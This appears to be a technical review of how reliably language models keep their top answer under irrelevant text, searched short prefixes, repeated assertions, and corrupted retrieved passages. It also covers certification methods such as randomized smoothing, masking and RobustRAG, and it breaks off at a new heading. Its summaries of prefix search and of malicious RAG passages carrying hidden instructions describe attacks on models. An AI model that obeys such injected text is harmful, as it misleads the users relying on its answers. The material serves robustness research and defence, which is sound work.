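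Few users would paste anything like pseudo-words into a prompt, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random real tokens, web pages, and earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark. All three types of text changed individual results. The earlier questions and answers caused the largest average change, perhaps because they looked most like the task. The questions affected by each type overlapped only partly, with an average correlation of 0.37 between types on MMLU-Pro.

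Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had a noticeable effect. For GPT-5.5, the drop in the worst-hit tenth stopped growing after about 100 tokens, while for GPT-5.4 it kept growing up to 10,000. The affected questions also changed with length. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the effects of 10 and 100 tokens was 0.59, but between 10 and 10,000 it was only 0.08. Testing with a short piece of irrelevant text is therefore of little use for predicting which questions a long one will affect.

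Models were more stable when they wrote out more reasoning before answering. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its average change per question on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop in the worst-hit tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, the drop in the worst-hit tenth shrank less, from 11.8 to 7.6. GPT-5.4 was much more stable with low reasoning than with none, but going from medium to high did not further reduce the drop in the worst-hit tenth.

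A longer reply can have a more stable final answer even though it has more tokens that could flip. Two chains of reasoning can use different words and reach the same result, and a model that works through a calculation has more chances to correct a slip. But more reasoning does not always make the answer more stable. On competition mathematics, rounding errors caused a spread in accuracy.

Irrelevant text can also push answers consistently in one direction, so the changes don't cancel out. In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose pronouns and found that minimal, uninformative context caused large, systematic shifts. The models' choices matched cultural gender stereotypes when there was no context, but adding context weakened or eliminated this link.

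### Whether robustness follows from competence

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness comes largely from mastering the task. They say questions are easy for a model that has mastered the task, however they are worded, so consistency improves with accuracy and needs less separate attention.

Nine open-weight models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question appeared in 24 set-ups, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the prompt and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question only if its output was the same in all 24. Across model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

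If a model is accurate with different prompts, its answers must agree on some questions. Suppose it is right on 95% of questions with each of two prompts. It is wrong on 5% with each, so at most 10% of questions can have a wrong answer, and both answers must be right on at least 90%. With $n$ prompts that each have accuracy $a$, all the answers must be right on at least a fraction $1 - n(1 - a)$ of the questions, or at least zero if this is negative.

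| Accuracy with each prompt | Both of 2 prompts right, at least | All 24 prompts right, at least | All 24 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| 97% | 94% | 28% | 48% |
| 99% | 98% | 76% | 79% |

With 24 prompts, a given accuracy guarantees much less agreement than it does with two. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same output for all 24 prompts on 81% to 94% of reviews. This is well above both the guaranteed minimum and the agreement expected if errors were independent, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use as their baseline.

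Independent errors are an easy baseline to beat, though, because some questions are harder than others. If a model always got the same 95 questions right and the same 5 wrong, it would have 95% accuracy and nearly perfect consistency. The results show that errors concentrate on particular questions, which fits the idea that easy questions stay easy, but not that improving a model's accuracy makes it consistent.

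Part of the correlation also follows from how the measurements are defined. The share of questions a model gets right in every set-up cannot exceed its average accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the average accuracy was 45%, so on average a model could be consistently right on at most 45% of them. To be consistent on any other question, it would have to give the same wrong answer 24 times.

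Models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in how much changes to the prompt affect them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. In the irrelevant-text experiment, GPT-5.4 was one point more accurate than GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro without reasoning, but its drop in the worst-hit tenth was more than twice as large.

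Training can make a model both more accurate and less stable. Zhang and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma 4 12B with the version trained to follow instructions, using the probability of the correct letter on MMLU. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, while the drop in the worst-hit tenth grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. This may be partly because the instruction-trained version gives more extreme probabilities, so the same shift in logits could move them further when answers are nearly tied. Olmo 3 7B also became more sensitive to irrelevant text as its accuracy improved during initial training.

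A model can also be consistent because it is always wrong. In results that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took from another benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B had 4% accuracy on financial questions but the highest robustness score of the 14 models listed, 0.63. That score measures how little a model's marks vary between versions of a question, so a model that gets zero on every version counts as perfectly robust on that question.

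Competence is still a useful explanation for much of the pattern. A plausible reason is that correct answers tend to have larger margins on tasks a model does well, although the study did not measure margins. But the recommendation to treat very high accuracy as a sign that a model is ready for use goes too far when every answer matters. Even on IMDB, the easiest of the six datasets, between 6% and 19% of reviews got a different output in at least one of the 24 set-ups.

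## Short prompts searched for to change the top token

A reworded question or a stray paragraph changes the top token by accident, but someone who wants a particular token to rank first can try adding many different pieces of text and keep the one that works.

### The tokens that some prompt can produce

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, analyse this with control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system, such as an aircraft, through an input signal. The system here is a language model with greedy decoding. The input is a prompt $u$ of at most $k$ tokens. It goes in front of a fixed starting text $x_0$, much as a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) goes in front of a user's message. The reachable set contains every output that some permitted prompt can produce. For a single output token, it is

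$$R^k(x_0) = \{\text{top token after } u + x_0 \;:\; |u| \le k\}$$

where $|u|$ is the number of tokens in the prompt.

As an invented example, suppose someone may put at most one of four tokens in front of "The capital of France is":

| Prefix | Top token |
|---|---|
| none | " Paris" |
| " Paris" | " Paris" |
| " the" | " Paris" |
| " a" | " the" |
| " Lyon" | " Lyon" |

The reachable set is " Paris", " the" and " Lyon". Allowing two-token prefixes adds 16 more to try, and one of them might put " a" first. Raising the length limit can enlarge the reachable set but never shrink it.

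To score a whole model, Bhargava and colleagues use a dataset of starting texts, each paired with a target output $y$. The model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if the share of targets outside the reachable set is at most ε:

$$\Pr[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,] \le \epsilon$$

If the dataset pairs the France text with each of the four tokens in turn, one-token prefixes can reach three of the four targets, so the condition holds for $k = 1$ and ε = 0.25. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier definition that considers only meaningful sentences. Bhargava and colleagues also allow gibberish in both the prompt and the starting text. *When control meets large language models* (2026) still uses their definitions.

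The top token is guaranteed to survive a set of prefixes exactly when the reachable set for those prefixes contains no other token. Finding one prefix in the set that puts a different token first therefore proves that the original token is not guaranteed to stay first. In the example, three of the five options leave " Paris" first, but the other two do not, so " Paris" has no such guarantee.

A model with a high ε is not necessarily robust. Suppose that for every starting text, the permitted prefixes could put only one other token first, out of a vocabulary of 65,536. A randomly chosen target would almost always be unreachable, so ε would be above 0.9999, yet every starting text would have a permitted prefix that changes its top token.

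### What the search found in 2023

Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on starting texts from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each pair of starting text and target token, they ran an automated search for a prefix of up to 10 tokens that would make the target the top-ranked next token. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
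|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| Each of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn uniformly from the whole ranking | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row covers 5,000 pairs for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. It is the easiest test because the true next token probably already ranked first or close to first on many of the starting texts. As the maximum prefix length increased, the share of targets the search missed fell roughly exponentially, at least up to 10 tokens.

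The second row is more informative about robustness. On average, the search found prompts that could each move one token to first place for between 64 and 67 of the 75 most likely tokens. It used only 25 starting texts for the smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40b, so these averages could differ on other texts.

In the last row, the search reached 286 of 616 targets. This is a poor result for control but a striking one for robustness. Because the targets were drawn uniformly from the whole ranking, it suggests that short prefixes could put roughly 30,000 of Falcon-7b's 65,536 tokens first on a typical starting text. Four or fewer prefix tokens were enough to put some of the least likely tokens first.

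No published work appears to have repeated this test on newer models. *GenCtrl* (2026) estimates controllability for some, including Qwen3-4B, but over dialogues instead of single tokens. The percentages are therefore best read as a result about three models from 2023.

### Why a low starting rank is no protection

Among the Falcon-7b targets that the search reached, the required prefix length was almost unrelated to the target token's starting rank. The starting log-probability also predicted the length poorly, except that tokens that were fairly likely to begin with never needed the longest prefixes.

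A target token's starting rank, like a margin, doesn't limit how far a prefix can move the logits. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 and the target has a probability of one in a billion, the target's logit is about 20 lower. To put the target first, a prefix must close that gap, which means moving at least one of the two logits by 10 or more.

Each success therefore gives a lower bound on how far a short prefix can move the logits. An upper bound for all 10-token prefixes would have to exceed all of these lower bounds, so the half-margin rule would guarantee that the top token survives only when its lead is very large.

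These results don't show how often an ordinary prefix would change the top token. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about $10^{48}$ prefixes of 10 tokens, and the search looked for one that worked without counting how many would. A top token could survive nearly all the text that people actually write and still be easy to displace with a prefix chosen for the purpose.

At one point, Bhargava and colleagues describe the 330 targets that the search missed as unreachable, but a longer search or a different method might reach some of them. As they say elsewhere, their experiments give a lower bound on the reachable set. For Falcon-7b, this means that ε is at most 0.536 on that dataset, and it could be much smaller.

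Proving that a token is unreachable takes an argument that covers every prefix. This is easy when the token's output vector is exactly halfway between those of two other tokens. Its logit is then always the average of their logits, whatever the hidden state. It can never be higher than both, so no prompt of any length can make it the sole top-ranked token. It is unknown whether any of the 330 missed targets are unreachable for a similar reason.

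### The Self-Attention Control Theorem

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a result that rules out some outputs of a single attention layer. Three learned matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. Attention takes a weighted average of the values, and the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$ is proportional to $e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}$, where $q_i$ is position $i$'s query, $k_j$ is position $j$'s key and $d$ is the number of entries in a key.

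The theorem takes a desired output vector for each position in the starting text. No prefix of $k$ tokens can produce these outputs if, at any position $i$,

$$r_i > \frac{k\,e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_v M_u}{g_i}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{key}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d}}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $r_i$ | Take position $i$'s output without any prefix. This is the length of the part at right angles to the desired vector. |
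| $k$ | The number of prefix tokens |
| $M_u$, $M_x$ | The greatest length of a prefix token's vector, and of a starting-text token's vector |
| $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_{key}$, $\sigma_v$ | The most that the query, key and value matrices can lengthen a vector (their largest singular values) |
| $e^{\alpha}$ | The largest weight, before normalization, that a starting-text position can put on a prefix token |
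| $\sigma_v M_u$ | The greatest possible length of a prefix token's value |
| $g_i$ | The total weight, before normalization, that position $i$ puts on the starting text |

To reach the desired vector exactly, the prefix has to cancel the part of the output orthogonal to that vector. Before normalization, the starting text contributes $g_i r_i$ to this part, and each prefix token contributes at most $e^{\alpha}\sigma_v M_u$, its largest possible weight times the largest possible length of its value vector. Normalization divides both contributions by the same total weight, so it doesn't affect whether they cancel. A prefix of $k$ tokens therefore cannot reach the desired vector exactly if $g_i r_i > k e^{\alpha}\sigma_v M_u$.

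For example, let $g_i$ be 100 and $r_i$ be 0.5, so that the prefix must cancel 50. If $e^{\alpha}$ is 3 and $\sigma_v M_u$ is 2, each prefix token contributes at most 6. Eight tokens contribute at most 48, so the theorem rules out every prefix of up to eight tokens. Nine tokens could contribute up to 54, so the theorem doesn't rule out a nine-token prefix. Doubling $g_i$ would make the output harder to reach, since the prefix would have to cancel 100. The inequality therefore contradicts the suggestion Bhargava and colleagues make in their discussion that a larger $g_i$ may make reachability easier.

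The limit can also be very loose, because $\alpha$ is an exponent and is calculated as if queries and keys were aligned as closely as possible. If $\alpha$ were 20, each prefix token could have a weight of up to 485 million, and the theorem would rule out almost nothing.

Even where the theorem excludes an output, it does not certify the top token. It rules out an exact vector and others along the same line, but a token can rank first across a region of hidden states. In the four-token example from the start, " Lyon" has the highest logit when the hidden state is (2, −1), (1, −3) or (0, −1), so proving that no prefix can produce (2, −1) does not rule out the other two. Certifying the top token would require excluding every state in which any rival comes first.

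The theorem also covers only one layer of a network that has dozens. It leaves out the feed-forward steps between attention layers and treats the starting text's vectors as fixed, which is true only in the first layer. From the second layer on, those vectors already contain information from the prefix, which gives the prefix another way to change the result. Bhargava and colleagues describe the extension to many layers as an open problem. Proofs that cover every edit up to a given size usually use a different method.

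### Repeating the same claim

A more natural way to steer a model is to tell it the desired answer repeatedly. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as the number of repetitions grows, up to 1,000, in six open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One of their prompts asked how many months Joseph Melville Broughton served as a US senator before he died, then stated that "Five" is true and ended with "Answer:".

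They prove that the hidden state at the end of the prompt approaches a fixed limit as the repetitions increase, so the logits do too. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers that mark position by rotating queries and keys, as many current models do. It assumes an unlimited context window and bounded internal vectors.

The proof uses the fact that copies of a sentence differ only in their distance from the end of the prompt. In such a model, the attention score for a given word varies with distance as a fixed mixture of waves. As copies are added, the average over them therefore approaches a fixed value, and so does the attention output, which is a ratio of two such averages. The researchers then show that this convergence carries over from each layer to the next.

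If one token leads all the others by $G$ in the limit, then after enough repetitions every logit stays within $G/2$ of its limiting value. By the half-margin condition, further repetition then can't change the top token. The theorem doesn't give the number of repetitions needed.

Hu, Luo and colleagues track the logit of the asserted answer minus that of the model's original answer. If this difference has a positive limit as repetitions increase, the asserted answer eventually overtakes the original. If the limit is negative, the asserted answer eventually stays behind, though it may lead at some smaller number of repetitions. The difference compares only two tokens, so a third could rank above both.

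After 1,000 repetitions, most layers had nearly settled. At least 87% of layers in every model and dataset met the researchers' criterion with a tolerance of 10% of the total shift, and between 34% and 95% met it with a tolerance of 1%. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in tests of one model persuading another. Repeating the conclusion a little made the message much more persuasive, but the number of repetitions had only a minor effect.

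### How strong the evidence for unpersuadable answers is

The paper claims that some answers survive any amount of repetition. It gives examples but doesn't report the overall share of answers that survived. It also tests a method for predicting which answers will change. The method estimates the limit of the logit difference and predicts a change if the estimate is positive. Its accuracy, averaged over the models, was between 80% and 86%, depending on the setting.

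The estimate uses the model's internal states from a run with the same repeated text, so these are not advance predictions. They also provide little information about the answers that survive. Besides accuracy, the paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted changes that happened with the share of actual changes that the method predicted. Accuracy also counts correct predictions of no change, which F1 ignores, so readers can use the two scores together to work out how many there were.

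When Hu, Luo and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions to push Mistral-7B from right answers to wrong ones, their method predicted whether the answer would change with 79.8% accuracy and an F1 of 88.6%. If F1 treats a change as the positive outcome, as is usual, only about 1% of cases were correct predictions of no change. That share is below 10% in every setting for five of the six models. Either nearly all the answers changed, or the method wrongly predicted a change for most of the answers that stayed the same.

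The sixth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had more unchanged answers, but that number may not have stabilized. By the same arithmetic, in the tests that pushed it from wrong answers to right ones, at most about 41% of answers had changed after 750 repetitions and at least 88% after 1,000. An answer that survived 750 repetitions could therefore still change after 250 more.

In the theorem's proof, the share of attention on everything outside the repeated sentence, including the question, shrinks to zero. In the limit, the logits depend only on the repeated sentence and the prompt's final token, so two different questions followed by the same repeated sentence would end up with the same probabilities. Hu, Luo and colleagues describe the limits as query-dependent, but by their proof, the limits can differ between questions only because the repeated sentences differ. If an answer survived unlimited repetition,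 it would not be because of the model's knowledge of the question.

At 1,000 repetitions, the question can still matter a lot. If a word in the question has an attention score 10 higher than each repeated token, it gets as much attention as $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) of them. A seven-token sentence repeated 1,000 times supplies only 7,000 tokens, so the word would still get 76% of the attention. After a million repetitions, it would get 0.3%. Some answers may survive in practice because the prompt is still far from the limit.

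The top answer may also stay the same but lose most of its lead. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that measures how far a context shifts the model's distribution over answers towards a target distribution, even if the greedy answer doesn't change.

### Why short prefixes can succeed where repetition fails

Ten well-chosen tokens can put an unlikely token first, while 1,000 copies of a direct assertion can fail to do so. These results are compatible because they concern different sets of prompts. The reachable set includes every token that at least one permitted prompt can put first. Repeating one sentence up to 1,000 times tests only 1,000 prompts, all saying the same thing, so a different prompt might still work even if all of those fail.

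A formula from the proof of the Self-Attention Control Theorem shows why quantity is a poor substitute for choice. At position $i$, the prefix's contribution to the attention output has a length of at most

$$\frac{k\,e^{\alpha}}{g_i + k\,e^{\alpha}}\;\sigma_v M_u$$

With the numbers from the earlier example, this limit is 0.46 for 10 tokens, 1.50 for 100 and 1.94 for 1,000. It never exceeds 2, however long the prefix. Once the added text has nearly all the attention, adding more of the same text has almost no further effect. Different text can still change the direction of the contribution, and the direction affects which token ranks first.

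The experiments also differ in ways that make their success rates hard to compare. Bhargava and colleagues added text before Wikipedia passages and allowed any string of tokens. Hu, Luo and colleagues added a plain English claim after a question. The two groups used different models, and neither tried both methods on the same prompts.

A model could keep its original answer to the Broughton question through 1,000 repetitions of "Five" and still switch to "Five" after a ten-token prefix that never mentions the number. Passing the repetition test is evidence that the model can withstand a user who repeats one claim in the same words, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand someone who can search for other words.

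## Guarantees that cover every change of a given size

Even if no tested change to a prompt flips the top-ranked token, an untested one may. A certificate is a proof that no change in a stated set causes a flip. If the set includes every way of replacing two tokens with any others, the certificate holds even against someone who knows everything about the model and has unlimited time to search.

If the set of possible changes is finite, one could in principle run the model on every changed prompt. A 100-token prompt has 4,950 pairs of positions, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion ways to fill each pair, so two substitutions give about 81 trillion prompts. Running them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 2,600 years. Four substitutions give about $10^{27}$ prompts.

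Allowing only certain replacements can still leave too many versions to check. If each of 100 words has four synonyms and any number of words can change, there are $5^{100}$ versions, or about $10^{70}$. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies text classifiers against this kind of change without trying every version, by building a new classifier that returns the most common prediction across many randomly altered copies of the text.

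### Voting over noisy copies

The general technique is randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave its best-known guarantee, which is tighter than those in two earlier papers. The method adds random noise to every pixel of an image, classifies the result, and repeats many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

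If someone alters the image slightly before the noise is added, the possible noisy versions of the altered image overlap heavily with those of the original, so the share of votes for each label can't change much. This is true however sensitive the network is, so there is no need to bound how much each layer amplifies a change.

If the top label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes, the runner-up gets $p_B$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer cannot change for any alteration whose length is below

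$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, $R$ is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of unaltered images. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, meaning the share of images on which it was correct and had a certificate for every alteration of length up to 0.5, was 49%. At a radius of 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%, from a classifier that used more noise and was correct on only 44% of unaltered images. An alteration of length 1.0 can turn one black pixel white in one colour channel, or change ten pixels by about a third as much.

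### A certificate from masking tokens

Tokens are discrete, so one can't add a little noise to them directly. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide most of the words instead. They make copies of the text, and in each copy they keep a random selection of words and replace the rest with a blank marker. The model classifies every copy, and the most common label becomes the final prediction. The same procedure works for next tokens if each copy's top token counts as a vote.

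Suppose each copy keeps 10 of a prompt's 100 tokens, and an adversary replaces two. A copy that hides both positions is identical for the original and the altered prompt, so its vote can't change. The first position is hidden with probability 90/100 and the second, given the first, with probability 89/99. The probability that a copy shows at least one changed token is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{90}{100}\cdot\frac{89}{99} = 0.191$$

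At worst, all of these copies switch their votes from the original winner to the runner-up. By the earlier rule for probability gaps, the winner is certain to stay first if its lead is more than 0.382, which is twice these copies' share.

In general, with $L$ tokens, $k$ kept and $d$ changed,

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{L-d}{k}\Big/\binom{L}{k}$$

and the lead must exceed $2\Delta$. For 10 tokens kept out of 100:

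| Tokens the adversary replaces | Copies that show a changed token | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 19.1% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 34.8% | 0.70 |
| 6 | 47.8% | 0.96 |
| 7 | 53.3% | more than 1, so impossible |

Keeping more tokens makes the copies easier to read but the guarantee weaker. If each copy kept 20 tokens, two substitutions would require a lead of 0.72. If each kept half, even one substitution would require a lead above 1. *CR-UTP* (2024), which deals with short trigger phrases that cause errors in almost any text, also concludes that the masking has to hide each trigger token more than half the time, so the model must work well on text that is mostly blanks.

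### Estimating the vote

There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 of 100 tokens, too many to count every vote. Instead, the method runs the model on a random sample of copies and calculates a lower limit on the winner's true share. If that limit is above 0.5 + Δ (0.691 for two substitutions), the winner keeps a majority after any permitted change.

Suppose 72% of the sampled copies vote for the winner. With 5,000 copies, the true share is at least 71% with 95% confidence, which is enough for a certificate. With 100 copies, the lower bound is only about 64%, which is too low for one.

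The certificate is therefore a proof with a small chance of error. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies and accepted a 5% chance that the limit for any one text is wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds on their hardware, and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. In a 100-token answer, each token would need its own vote. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, each vote could have only about a 0.05% chance of error, which requires more copies or a larger lead.

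The system in use also has to sample, so Cohen and colleagues let it abstain when the sampled vote is too close. On ImageNet, a prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The guarantee rules out a different winner in the full vote, but an adversary may still bring the vote close enough to a tie to make the system abstain.

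### Results on short texts

Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to label partly masked texts. They tested it on AG News, which contains news items labeled by topic, and SST2, which contains short texts labeled as positive or negative. According to the paper, the "median words" are the largest number of changed words for which at least half of the test texts were correctly classified and certified.

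| Words hidden | AG News accuracy | AG News median words | SST2 accuracy | SST2 median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

The topic of a news item is usually clear from any few of its words, so the classifier still performs well under heavy masking. Sentiment often depends on one or two words, and the model can't determine it from a copy that hides them. With 90% of the words hidden, accuracy on SST2 was no better than chance.

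The certified figures look one word too high. With 40% of the words hidden, a single changed word stays visible in about 60% of copies, so no certificate is possible, yet the table has a median of one. The published pseudocode may explain this, because it starts with zero changed words, adds one each time the condition holds, and returns the first number for which it fails. If the experiments did the same, the paper's headline results should be four words for AG News and one for SST2, instead of five and two.

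Zeng and colleagues also relax the condition in a way that isn't safe. Among copies that show a changed word, the winner can lose only the votes it already had, so they multiply Δ by β, the winner's share of the votes in those copies. This is valid if β is calculated for the positions the adversary changes. But they estimate it for random positions, where it is close to the winner's overall share, and an adversary would choose the words that matter most.

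Suppose the winner has 68% of the vote and two words can change in the 100-token prompt. Under the relaxed condition, it keeps 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.191 = 0.55, which counts as certified. But if every copy that showed either of two decisive words voted for the winner, changing those words could lower its share by the full 19 points, to 49%. Setting β to 1 covers this case.

### The vote and the original model can disagree

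The most serious objection to smoothing is that the certificate covers the winner of the vote, not the model's own top token. The original model reads the whole prompt, and its top token may differ from the winner of the vote. That token may also change under an edit that the certificate covers, because the certificate only limits the share of masked copies whose votes can change. *RobustMask* (2025), which protects document-ranking systems with masking, describes the smoothed model as a substitute for the target model.

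The substitute can be a poor one for a language model that follows instructions. Suppose a 100-token prompt contains the instruction "Do not translate the text below". If each copy keeps 10 tokens, 90% of copies lack the word "not". If the instruction is eight tokens long, about one copy in four billion contains all of it. A large majority of the votes might then be for translating the text, and the certificate would guarantee that this wrong behaviour survives any two substitutions, even though the original model would have followed the instruction.

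A developer could exempt the instruction from masking, so that every copy includes it in full. The certificate would then cover only changes to the rest of the prompt, which may be acceptable if the developer controls the instruction and the risk comes from pasted text.

Another remedy is to repair the masked copies. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) applies the masking certificate to a large language model, allowing any word to replace any other. Its sequel, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), notes that the smoothed model's performance depends largely on how well the language model handles masked input, so it adds a denoising step before the model answers. The proof still holds if the denoiser sees only the masked copy, because identical masked copies produce each answer with the same probability.

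*CluCERT* (2025) replaces masked words with words of similar meaning, which produces more natural copies but makes each replacement depend on the masked word. If an adversary changes "good" to "dreadful", masking that word no longer makes the two copies identical, because one may contain "fine" and the other "awful". The simple counting argument therefore fails, and a proof needs a limit on how different the replacements can be. Certificates against synonym substitution get this limit by assuming a fixed list of synonyms for each word. Zeng and colleagues object that the defender can't know which list an attacker will use, and some attack programs choose from up to 50 alternatives for a word.

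These guarantees also don't cover the short prefixes from the previous section, because those prefixes add tokens instead of replacing them. Some defences handle added text by deleting tokens at random. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews this work and describes a method that can certify against very long added suffixes, though its certified accuracy depends closely on its detector's accuracy on the original text. That guarantee covers the detector's classification of a prompt, which is a simpler output than the next token of an answer.

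### Reading each retrieved passage separately

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A document from an attacker can contain false claims or instructions aimed at the model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG, which uses the natural divisions between passages instead of random masks.

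In the version closest to the gap condition, the model reads each passage in a separate run, together with the full question, instructions and answer so far. Each run gives a probability for every possible next token. The software ignores passages that lead the model to answer "I don't know" with high probability, and adds up each token's probabilities across the other runs. If the top token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, the software adds that token to the answer. Otherwise it adds the token the model predicts without any passages. It repeats this for each token.

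Suppose the software averages the probabilities from ten passages. Corrupting one passage can at most change its probability for the top token from 1 to 0 and its probability for the runner-up from 0 to 1. Each average moves by at most 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 0.2. With η at zero, an averaged gap above 0.2 guarantees that the next token stays the same.

The paper's exact condition uses sums over the passages that the attacker leaves alone. If $A$ and $B$ are the two highest totals among them and $k'$ is the number of malicious passages, the top token is certain when

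$$A - B > \eta + k'$$

With one malicious passage and η at zero, the lead must exceed 1, or 0.1 when divided by ten. In the paper's main setting, a malicious web page pushes the lowest-ranked of the ten results off the list. Losing that result can reduce the averaged gap by 0.1, and the malicious page can reduce it by another 0.1. The threshold is half the previous figure because the paper's condition excludes the lost result from the start, leaving only the second reduction.

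No single passage can contribute more than 1 to the lead, so at least two of the untouched passages must favour the answer. This requirement is reasonable, because if an honest passage and a malicious one contradicted each other and nothing else was relevant, nobody could tell which was honest. But it also means the method can't certify an answer that appears on only one page and is poorly suited to questions that require combining facts from several pages.

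A threshold η of at least $k'$ gives a second kind of protection, because the attacker can then never insert a token of their own choice. At most, they can decide at some steps whether the software uses the combined token or the one predicted without passages. The certification program follows both branches at each such step, collects every answer that could result, and takes the worst score among them.

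### How many answers the method certifies

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question-answering dataset, with ten Google results per question and one malicious passage. The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct with η set to zero. Questions in RealtimeQA and Natural Questions take short answers. For the multiple-choice questions, each passage counts as one vote for an option. An "added" passage replaces the lowest-ranked result, while a "rewritten" one can replace any of the ten.

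| Questions | Accuracy with no attack | Certified, one passage added | Certified, one passage rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 62% | 37% | 23% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 62% | 29% | 13% |

An ordinary system that puts all ten passages in one prompt scored 69% on the RealtimeQA short answers with no attack, but had no certified accuracy. A different version of RobustRAG, which combines keywords from ten separate answers, scored 71% with no attack and 38% certified. It may do better partly because correct answers can begin with different tokens. If half the passages lead to "Everest" and half to "Mount Everest", the first token's probability is split even though the passages agree.

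When Xiang and colleagues inserted a passage with hidden instructions, the ordinary system's accuracy on the RealtimeQA short answers fell to 5%, while the token-by-token version of RobustRAG still scored 57%. Against a passage full of false claims, RobustRAG scored 56%. Its accuracy under the worst possible added passage is therefore between 37%, the certified minimum, and 56%. A better attack or a tighter proof might narrow that range.

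Longer answers are harder to guarantee. In a test on short biographies written by Llama-2-7B-Chat, another model scored the results from 0 to 100. The ordinary system scored 71.8, while RobustRAG with η at 4 scored 62.4 with no attack and had a certified score of 41.6. With η at 1, it scored 70.6 with no attack and had a certified score of 38.8. The 38.8 is not strictly a guarantee, because some questions had more than a thousand possible answers. For those, the researchers scored a random sample of 100 and took the lowest score, so an answer outside the sample could score lower.

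The method takes much less computation than smoothing because it needs only one run per passage, and each run reads a short prompt. Xiang and colleagues found that the token-by-token version took 1.16 to 2.87 times as long as the ordinary system across three tasks, one of them tested with two different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. They say popular smoothing methods for classification increase computation more than 100-fold. But their models date from 2023, and the token-by-token version needs access to next-token probabilities at every step. They didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because it would have required too many calls to OpenAI's servers.

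*PRA-RAG* (2026) adapts the idea to models that users can reach only through such a service, including GPT-5-mini. In its default test, one of eight retrieved texts is malicious. The method samples several groups of three texts and combines their internal representations. For closed models, Llama3-8B produces the representations and turns the combined one back into text, which the closed model uses as context for its final answer. Limiting how far the combined representation can move would not by itself guarantee that the answer stays the same, because a small movement could still change the text that the model reads.

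Isolation avoids the problem of masked instructions, because every run includes the full question and instructions. But the certificate still covers the combined system rather than the model reading all the passages together. It also covers only changes to the passages, so a user who rewords the question gets no guarantee of the same answer.

### Certificates for random changes to newer models

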